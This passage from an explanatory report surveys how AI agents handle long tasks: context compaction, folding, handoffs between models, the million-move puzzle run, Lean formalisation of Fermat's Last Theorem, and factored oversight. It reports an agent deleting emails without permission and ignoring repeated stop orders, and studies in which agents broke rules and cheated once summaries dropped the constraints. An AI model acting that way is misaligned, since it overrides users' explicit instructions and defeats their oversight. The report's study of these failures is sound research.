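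In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost this habit. The engineer dropped the fresh starts and ran the whole project in one session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same case to show that a harness contains assumptions about a model's weaknesses, which can become outdated with a new model.

The March harness still relied on written handoffs, but between agents with different roles. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator tested the running program for faults. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator used a file to agree on what would count as finished. The agreement for one stage of building a video game maker had 27 criteria.

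The engineer compared this harness with a single agent on the same one-sentence request. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player. The harness produced a playable game, but at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written agreements, because the harness also had a planner, a separate evaluator and a far larger budget. With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator check it once at the end. The evaluator then helped mainly with the parts the model could only just manage.

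### What each method keeps

When the context fills up, an agent can continue a task in four common ways. It can compact the context, start with a fresh one, look up stored records, or fold away the steps of each finished subtask.

| Method | What stays in the context | What leaves the context | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary, sometimes with the latest messages | The rest of the history | The harness decides when, and a model decides what to write |
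| Fresh start | Standing instructions, and whatever the new agent reads from notes and files | The whole conversation | The outgoing agent writes the note, in a form the developer chose |
| Retrieval | A summary and the location of a stored copy | The full history, which stays on disk | The continuing agent decides what to look up |
| Folding | All the steps of unfinished subtasks, and a short result from each finished one | The steps of finished subtasks | The agent decides where a subtask begins and ends, and what to report |

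Most harnesses start compaction when the context is 90 to 95% full, which may be in the middle of a subtask. Folding happens when a subtask ends and the agent knows the result. An agent that folds also starts each subtask with the main history still in its context, whereas a subagent may get only a written assignment. Folding can therefore lose information only when the agent returns from the subtask to the main task.

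A detail can still be lost when the agent folds away a subtask. Suppose the agent in the online shop opens a subtask to find out how to log in to the bank's refund service. It reads the documentation, returns the login method and folds away the rest, including the line about euros, which is irrelevant to the login question at that point.

### Which method works best

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of compaction in one harness. The agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild programs or train small language models. No version did reliably better than asking the model to summarise its own work. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, raising the threshold at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens also made little difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 38% on the research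 papers at the lowest threshold and about 60% at 260,000 tokens or more.

One version saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but scores did not improve. On the research papers, the two newer models stayed near their usual scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 38% to about 24%. Each figure comes from only three papers with two runs each, so the drop may be due to chance. The file probably did not help because the agent's code and results were already on disk in a more convenient form, and because an agent will not look up a forgotten fact unless its context gives some sign that something is missing.

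Changing which model wrote the summary affected some models more than others. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 59% to 43% and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 38% to 18%, but Opus 4.6 did about as well as before.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared folding with compaction and with an uncut history, using the open model Seed-OSS-36B. The folding and compaction agents had a window of about 32,000 tokens, which they could refill up to ten times. The table shows the share of tasks solved before and after the same reinforcement learning, on 150 difficult searches and 500 software bugs.

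| Method | Searches, untrained | Bugs, untrained | Searches, trained | Bugs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncut history, up to 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Compaction | 38.6% | 48.8% | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding | 42.0% | 49.2% | 56.7% | 56.4% |

Without training, both ways of shortening the history did worse than keeping it. Training removed most of that disadvantage, and the remaining gaps could be due to chance. Folding was clearly better on searches only after a special form of training that penalised the model for filling its main history and for straying outside a subtask. The model then solved 62.0% of the searches and 58.0% of the bugs. Its main history held about 8,000 tokens on average, although it processed more than 100,000 per task. The results suggest that an agent has to learn what to fold, just as Yan thought agents would have to learn how to communicate.

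Spine, which Xiang and colleagues built for Codex, lets agents open a subtask within a subtask, which Sun and colleagues' agents could not do. Before each call to the model, Spine assembles a context with the full record of every unfinished subtask and only the results of finished ones, and marks which subtasks are still open. Xiang and colleagues compared Spine with other methods on 98 dependent changes to seven existing software projects, using GPT-5.6 Sol for every method.

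| Method | Score | Changes completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with its usual compaction | 38.1% | 14 | $681 |
| A second model trims the history | 36.5% | 12 | $1,099 |
| Folding at one level, without training | 37.1% | 13 | $596 |
| A subagent for every subtask | 42.4% | 17 | $1,750 |
| Spine | 42.6% | 19 | $461 |

A difference of five completed changes in seven projects could partly be luck, but Spine also completed more changes than ordinary harnesses with three other models. Folding at one level did about as well as compaction, as it had in Sun and colleagues' coding test before training. When Xiang and colleagues limited Spine to one level, its score fell by 5.6 to 7.8 points on three projects. Removing the marks for open subtasks lowered the score by nearly as much. It also raised the average input from 60,000–78,000 tokens to 118,000–129,000, probably because agents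 lost track of open subtasks and closed them late.

Subagents scored almost the same as Spine at nearly four times the cost. Separating the subtasks therefore seems to have helped, but using separate agents to do it mostly added cost. Subagents can work in parallel, but Spine also allows this for independent subtasks.

### Handing unfinished work to a different model

Sometimes a different model continues the work. A user may start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when it gets stuck, or let a strong model solve the hard part and a cheap one finish. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions on 500 real software bugs, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model always received the edited files, but what else it received varied. The table shows the share of bugs fixed,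 averaged over seven switching points.

| What the second model received | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
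| *Weak model alone* | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| *Strong model alone* | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

(The scores for a model working alone differ by direction because each column counts only the bugs on which a switch took place.)

A strong model taking over from a weak one did best when it received only the files, without the history. With GPT, adding the full history lowered the success rate by 12 points. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the weak model's wrong turns anchor the strong model, whereas Tran and Kiela's ideal agent would have ignored the unhelpful parts. When a weak model took over from a strong one, the history helped. Without it, the weak models fixed fewer bugs and took more steps, presumably to rediscover what the strong model had already worked out.

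Passing on the full history was also expensive. When Opus 4.7 took over from Haiku 4.5 with that history, the average cost per bug was $1.61, compared with $0.72 for Opus alone. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 per bug, including the cost of the discarded work, and fixed more bugs. Ganz and colleagues call this combined loss of quality and money the handoff tax.

They ran each bug once per setting, so small differences between the rows mean little. They also fixed the switching points in advance, whereas a user would more likely switch when a model is struggling. No model took over from its own earlier run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of another model's reasoning from that of a long history full of mistakes.

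*AgentBaton* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the direction of the handoff. Strong models did better when they received a weak model's history as a log file than when the harness put it straight into their context. When GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3 handed over to a weaker model, putting the history in the context usually worked better. This didn't hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because it doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so its history contains less that a successor can use.

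The kind of task also matters. Ganz and colleagues report that on hard web searches, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 96% of its advantage over Luna even when given Luna's full history. Pages a weak model finds are still useful evidence, but its theory about a bug may be wrong.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest what to archive or delete in a real email inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It had handled a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In the real inbox, it began to trash and archive hundreds of emails without approval.

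Willison quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost the instruction in the process. Screenshots show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing and telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept looking for old emails to delete.

Only Yue has given an account of the cause, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* cautiously says that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" the emails. Losing the original instruction in compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, which Yue sent afterwards. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had tried beforehand to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files but may have missed one.

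An experiment shows the explanation is at least plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction, and compacted its history at 100,000 tokens. They then told it to continue, without giving it permission to delete anything. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

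### Why a summary drops a standing instruction

A summary written to continue a task naturally covers the goal, the finished work, the current state and the next step, so it can leave out a standing instruction such as "Don't act until I tell you to," which is none of these. An agent that obeys this instruction also leaves little trace of it in the history, because obeying means not doing something. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

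An agent can recover a forgotten goal more easily than a forgotten restriction. If it is converting a shop's prices to cents, it can infer that goal from the half-converted code, but not the owner's instruction to leave the invoices alone until January. Salle and colleagues found that goals were also lost less often in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of the instructions overall. It dropped only 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

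In another test, the task came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the model had explicit instructions to include lasting constraints. A model usually writes each new summary from the previous one, so a rule that is lost rarely comes back. Salle and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zahn and Chana that found the same compounding loss with facts.

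Part of the increase may come from differences between models, because the GPT models compacted most often and also dropped the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so this experiment shows that summaries omit rules but not that losing the rules caused the cheating.

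*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives better evidence on cause. Chen gave seven models the same nine tasks. Each task included a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and a later request that would break it. With the rule in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of cases. In a check of 81 compacted cases, the summary kept the rule in 18, and the models never broke it in those cases. In the other 63, they broke it 40% of the time.

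Chen then edited the summaries by hand. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the rules when it worked from its own summaries, but 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. An agent can therefore look reliable only because its summaries are good.

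Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which exaggerates the problem. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%. Shorter notes also lost more in the ledger experiment. The effect also depended on the type of rule. Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company policies by 50 points but violations of safety norms by only 6, because models mostly follow those norms without being told.

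Across the summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested, only 17% of the instructions they inserted survived, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' sessions. Many of Wang and colleagues' histories were separate conversations joined together, so an instruction at the beginning could reasonably look irrelevant by the end. Most of the summaries also came from small open models. But even with unaltered coding-agent histories and constraints from real bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

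### Keeping rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues found that users could usually make an instruction slightly more likely to survive by marking it as important, repeating it or giving it late in the conversation, but instructions could still be lost with any of these methods.

Keeping rules out of the summary is more reliable. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any standing instruction to a separate list, and append that list to every summary. The list contained 90 to 95% of the instructions, and the model followed them on 93 to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%. Chen copied the rule unchanged into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and stopped all violations in the main test. Rules in the system message, which harnesses normally leave out of compaction, also survived. Any rule in a prompt that the harness reuses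 to start every session is protected in the same way.

A list of this kind includes only the rules its collector recognises. Wang and colleagues' model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss the line about euros in the bank's documentation. An agent may also break a rule that survives compaction. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to the email agent right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. The rest of the summary was unchanged, and in some sessions it may still have described deletion as the task.

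When an action is hard to undo, such as deleting email, the harness can enforce the rule itself. If OpenClaw's email tool had blocked every deletion that Yue had not confirmed, the agent could have forgotten the instruction without doing harm. This works for rules that a program can check, such as asking before deleting, but not for rules such as keeping the code simple.

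## Two tasks where the handoff can carry everything needed

The writer of a handoff note usually has to guess what the next agent will need. In a few tasks there is little to guess, because a short text contains everything the next agent needs from the earlier work. Agents have finished two very large tasks of this kind, a puzzle with more than a million moves and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

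### A new agent for every move

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 3 for two disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In 2025, leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one context usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost every time with more.

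In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with twenty disks without a wrong move. They used a new agent for every move. Each agent's prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent answered with the next move and the resulting position, and the harness passed only these two from one agent to the next.

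In one standard strategy for an even number of disks, the smallest disk moves on every other turn, always one peg to the right, or back to the first peg if it is on the last. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. With two disks, the first agent moves the small disk to the middle peg. The second agent reads that the small disk has just moved, so it moves the large disk to the third peg, and the third agent puts the small disk on top.

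None of these agents needs to know how the disks got to where they are. Each of the twenty disks is on one of three pegs, and the disks on a peg must be in order of size, so there are 3^20 possible positions, about 3.5 billion. Any of them can be recorded in 32 bits. The prompts stay the same length throughout, so no agent needs a long context.

### What a million handoffs require

Suppose each handoff has the same small, independent chance of corrupting the position, and nothing repairs the damage. If that chance is one in a million, the run has only a 35% chance of reaching the end intact. For a 95% chance of reaching the end intact, the chance of corruption per handoff would have to be about one in 20 million. In the ledger experiment, each handoff had an estimated chance of about 3.5% of spoiling a good run. That rate would ruin half of all runs within 20 handoffs.

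No model is that reliable by itself. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got roughly one short answer in 1,000 wrong, so a chain with one agent per move would probably have failed within the first thousand moves. The harness ran several agents on every move, counted identical answers, and accepted the first answer that was k votes ahead of every other. Each answer included the move and the new position, so the vote also checked the text handed to the next agent.

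The effect of the margin k follows from a short argument. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong answers are the same. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and any particular order of those votes has probability p^(w+k)(1 − p)^w. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w(1 − p)^(w+k). The winning sequence is always (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, so the right answer wins with probability

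P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and a run of s moves succeeds with probability P^s. For the twenty-disk puzzle, the formula gives these chances of finishing without an error:

| Margin of votes (k) | One answer in 1,000 wrong | One answer in 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a margin of three votes, which required at least 3.1 million answers. When one answer in 1,000 is wrong, each vote added to the margin makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely, so even much longer tasks would need only a slightly larger margin.

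The formula assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, though, some moves were harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The harness also discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and discarding an answer wastes little work when it contains a single move.

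Voting can't supply a fact that none of the agents has. If three refund agents in the online shop received the assignment without the line about euros, all three would probably send the bank an amount in cents, and voting would not catch the mistake.

Voting would cost more if each agent made more moves, because two answers would then have to match on the whole sequence. If one move in 1,000 is wrong, then by Meyerson and colleagues' formula, agents that made 1,000 moves each would cost nearly three times as much as agents that made one, and agents that made 10,000 would cost about 22,000 times as much. The ledger agents did best with about five transactions each because every handoff carried a risk. Where voting removes almost all of that risk, the case for handing over after every step is much stronger.

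### Why few tasks have such a small state

Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the strategy, so the run tested whether agents could carry out a plan, not devise one. They acknowledge that a short program would also solve the puzzle. They describe the result as something many agents can do that a single agent cannot, but the earlier single agents had neither fresh contexts nor voting, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

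Most real work has a far larger state. To continue converting the shop's prices, an agent might need the code, the database layout, the bank's documentation and the owner's wishes. Correct answers are also harder to count, because two correct versions of the refund code would almost never be identical. In the puzzle, correct answers match exactly because each position has one right next move under the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but the model could be wrong.

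### Fermat's Last Theorem and the first failed attempts

Mathematical proofs have a much larger state than the puzzle, but their parts have unusually clear boundaries. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalising such a proof means rewriting it in a language like Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the steps that human readers fill in for themselves.

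Anthropic reports that Claude's first attempts at this in 2026 had some early success, but that the agents quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. These attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the finished proof, not counting generated boilerplate.

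The agents then switched to Prove2Me, an online platform developed by the Columbia University group of Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof and keeps a graph of which statements depend on which.

Suppose the goal is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One agent posts two smaller statements, or lemmas, where lemma A says that n³ − n is always divisible by 2 and lemma B says that it is always divisible by 3. Without proving either lemma, the agent proves that the goal follows from them, since any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. Lean accepts this proof on the condition that the two lemmas hold. The graph now links the goal to A and B and lists both lemmas as open.

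Two other agents can then take one lemma each. Since n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the agent with lemma A only has to show that one of two neighbouring numbers is even. The agent with lemma B must show that one of three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. Neither agent needs to know that the goal exists. Once Lean accepts both proofs, the platform marks the goal as proved, and nobody has to assemble the parts.

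In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call a proof that relies on open statements a proof-sketch. An agent can write further proof-sketches for those statements, dividing the problem as far as necessary. A new agent can query the graph for statements that are still open, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the project's state from notes. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for existing results before writing new ones.

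### Eleven days and 29,511 theorems

With Prove2Me, dozens of agents completed the proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and generated about six billion output tokens. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem but no other mathematics. Peng occasionally told the agents which parts to do first.

The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, on which it builds. Each theorem took an average of about 440 lines and 200,000 output tokens. The agents' output, not counting what they read, would fill a million-token context window about 6,000 times.

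The earlier failures and the later success suggest that the graph helped a great deal, but Anthropic reports no run that changed only the platform. It is also unclear how much the platform helped in other users' projects. In the largest that Chen and colleagues list, six agents on two consumer subscriptions produced 151,000 lines from a textbook in 13 days. An earlier group of 30,000 agents took seven days and about $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook. The later agents ran on stronger models, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the models from that of the platform with their data.

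### Why a theorem can be used without its proof

An agent that uses lemma A needs only its statement and the definitions in that statement, not the proof or the ideas and failed attempts behind it. If the lemma only holds under certain conditions, the statement has to include them, and Lean rejects any later proof that ignores one. In the shop, by contrast, a subagent can report "refunds converted, tests pass" without mentioning that the bank accepts only euros.

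Lean also removes the need to trust the agent that did the work. It rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so an error like the ledger agents' wrong balance can't pass unnoticed from one proof to the next. Software tests give a weaker guarantee because they check only the cases someone included, while a proof of lemma A covers every whole number.

Statements on Prove2Me can't change once an agent has published them. An agent that wants a different lemma has to post a new one, so existing proofs stay valid. In an ordinary repository, an agent may change a function that others depend on, and they find out when their own code breaks. Prove2Me also saves computing time by keeping the proofs in separate files. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed.

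### False lemmas that look useful

Lean can check that a conclusion follows from a lemma before anyone knows whether the lemma is true. Suppose the first agent had aimed to prove that n³ − n is always divisible by 12, and had posted a lemma that n³ − n is always divisible by 4. Lean would accept the proof-sketch, because this lemma and lemma B together imply the goal. But the new lemma is false, since n = 2 gives 6. The agent assigned to prove this lemma could work for a long time before noticing.

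A false lemma can't make the final theorem appear proved, as long as Lean is sound, because nobody can complete the lemma's proof. But it can waste a lot of work, including that of agents that have built further results on it. On Prove2Me, an agent can submit a disproof. In a project on a different theorem, one agent's lemma lacked a condition for a special case, and a second agent disproved it. The first agent then posted a corrected version, which the final proof used.

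During the Fermat run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes several errors they caught. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement at 10:10 am, corrected it, and by 12:54 pm had proved the whole branch that depended on it.

A single review did not always catch an error. On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma on the basis of a general argument. Another agent worked through a specific case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma. That evening, a reviewer withdrew its approval of another statement after a different agent objected. The reviewer had cancelled a multiplication on both sides of an equation where this isn't allowed. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, twice 3 and twice 9 both give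 6, so cancelling the doubling would wrongly make 3 and 9 the same hour. Anthropic doesn't report how many false statements the agents caught, or how much time they spent on those they missed.

A true statement can also fail to show how hard it is to prove. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, until a checker noticed that the planned proof needed one of the hardest theorems in the project, which the agents expected to take months. In the opposite case, an agent treated a statement as a fairly large job until a reviewer suggested a proof of a few lines that relied mainly on two lemmas already on the platform. This was context loss even though the graph contained both lemmas, because the statement gave no sign that they were relevant.

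The graph doesn't record why an attempt failed unless an agent writes it down. Prove2Me has a discussion channel for such findings. According to Infobae's *Crean una herramienta matemática que funciona en tiempo real resolviendo problemas* (2026), a later website for work on P versus NP, an open problem in computer science, requires an agent that gives up on a lemma to explain whether the statement seems weak or false.

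### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. An agent might leave out a condition or define a term in a way that makes the theorem trivial. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements faithfully expressed the original claim. The problem also affects Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' agents work on open mathematical problems. The site reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. However, *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, published by Tom's Guide, notes that some were valid proofs of wrongly stated problems.

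On Prove2Me, people therefore check the statement of the main theorem, the definitions it uses and a few important lemmas, but not the thousands of smaller statements that agents add. Even this usually requires reading Lean, so the platform uses a form of clean-context reviewer. An agent that sees only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematical language, and a person compares the translation with the original mathematics. Because the agent has never seen the original, it can't use it to fill in a condition that the code is missing.

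Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check this way because its statement fits on one line and uses only basic arithmetic. If an agent had defined an advanced concept too narrowly, the concept might be useless for other mathematics. The theorem would still stand, because the final proof would have had to prove that one-line statement.

Checking each proof separately can also miss circular reasoning. If the proof of lemma A relied on lemma B and the proof of B relied on A, each would pass its own check, but neither lemma would be proved. For this reason, after the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent advised the team to call it "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform and confirmed that they fit together as a single project. Two outside checking programs also accepted the result, and one of them confirmed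 that the final statement was the intended one.

### Correct but full of copies

Working from statements alone also led to duplication, which none of these checks measure. Because each agent proved its theorem in isolation, many agents wrote the same supporting material. Claude later assessed the proof at Anthropic's request and found that about a fifth of all lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The planners in Cursor's old system had similarly duplicated code.

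By the same assessment, the proof is hard to read and maintain. The team removed the agents' comments before publication because the comments mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. A routine update of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% of them needed individual repair. Anthropic doesn't consider the proof ready for Mathlib, whose contributors write general results for others to reuse. A formal statement can therefore give an agent everything it needs to use a theorem, but someone who later has to repair the proof needs more.

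### One lead and 999 helpers

In November 2026, Anthropic repeated the formalisation with a team of 1,000 agents on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. This time the agents had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long. Those ratios imply about two billion output tokens and just under two million lines.

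Anthropic gave the agents the final theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, each with a one-line description (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They also received the definitions used in these statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas that the earlier run had already proved. The prompt made one agent the lead, with instructions to divide the work among the other 999. It included no further advice on how to prove the theorem or organise the team, though the harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left.

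Each agent worked on its own virtual machine because a single shared machine had reached its limits with about 100 agents. Agents uploaded their proofs to a shared repository, where a program checked them. Anthropic also supplied an empty database that all the agents could read and change at the same time.

The lead decided what the database should contain and, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, created five tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. The agents had built a simple substitute for part of Prove2Me. An agent could claim a subtask in the database, see what others had finished, and get the exact mathematics from the Lean files.

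At first, the lead gave each of the 60 statements to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three. The helpers judged 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead postponed those and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. The team then returned to the harder statements. Over time, the helpers began to create and claim subtasks themselves, so the lead didn't hold up 999 agents.

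The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof relies on. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at under 1%. When almost everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They kept dividing every piece that was still too large, which produced a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They completed the theorem after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

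A tree this deep would be risky in most other work. On Yuan and colleagues' everyday assignments, scores fell with each additional level of subagents. In the proof, an agent that split a statement could check in Lean that the smaller statements were enough to prove the larger one, so an omission would show up at once. The subagents also worked out how to divide the proof themselves, whereas Carlini had to divide the work for the agents stuck on Linux.

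The November run shows that a capable team can manage without Prove2Me, but it doesn't show that the platform was unnecessary in August. The November team was given the definitions and the 59 intermediate statements, which were a large part of the plan that the earlier agents had to work out, and mistakes in them had been a major risk. The November team also had a newer model and many more agents. Less copying doesn't explain most of the difference in length between the proofs. Without the generated boilerplate and all the exact copies, the August proof still has about eight million lines, more than four times as many as in November. Martin calls the November run a toy experiment. To find out how much the supplied material helped, Anthropic would have to give the same team only the final theorem.

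## What these results suggest about oversight divided among model instances

Lean checked every proof in the Fermat project, so nobody had to judge whether an agent's part was sound. Most programs and research reports have no such checker, so a person or a model has to read them. Factored oversight divides that reading among overseers who each see only a part, and a few experiments have tested it directly. In the earliest experiments, the workers who each saw only a part were people.

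### Programmers in relay

Ought hoped to train models on the way people think. *Factored Cognition* says the only concrete method Ought knew of was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts, which a model could then imitate on a large scale. The plan depends on whether people can solve hard problems in such small pieces.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a test with 103 volunteer programmers in late 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then passed the code and a shared notes document to someone who had seen none of the work. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

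That rate is hard to interpret by itself. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 of the chains had more than five players, most players had little practice, and nobody solved the same puzzles alone for comparison. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

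In the longest chain, 41 players worked for almost seven hours in total, and one wrong line of code survived to the end. Every player could read that line, but each player's ten minutes was too short to work out what such a large program was supposed to do and where it went wrong.

One player recalls opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and finding no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the material took all ten minutes available. The same player made the most progress on self-contained jobs, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle. Finding bugs was harder to separate from the rest of the work, because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code. That is a bad sign for divided oversight, since much of an overseer's work is finding bugs.

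### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), tested whether people could check arguments. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then wrote an argument for the claim, made up of subclaims, each with short quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

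Each judge assessed a single step without seeing the review, deciding either whether the quotes supported a subclaim or whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four judges rated every step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges also saw the arguments, 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones passed under the most favourable rule for combining the ratings. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and the choice of rule mattered a lot because judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Under another reasonable rule, 9 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed.

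Missing context explains some of these errors. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", so a judge could easily imagine teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. The clues to their age were scattered across the review, so the opposing expert could not fit them into a short quote. Ought describes such cases as ones where the claim is more than 60% likely given the quote alone, but less than 10% likely given the full text.

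Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the film was political and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic view of history. The judge of the last step had all the subclaims and needed to notice that none of them connected the excitement to the politics. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. The opposing expert couldn't point out missing evidence, because no quote from a review states that evidence is absent.

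Ought proposed larger arguments with simpler steps, and rebuttals in the expert's own words. These might have helped in both cases, but the experiment didn't test them.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI divided both a task and its supervision. They used GPT-3, whose context window of 2,048 tokens was far too small for a novel. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, until it had summarised the whole book. People compared alternative summaries at each level, and the researchers used their preferences to train the model.

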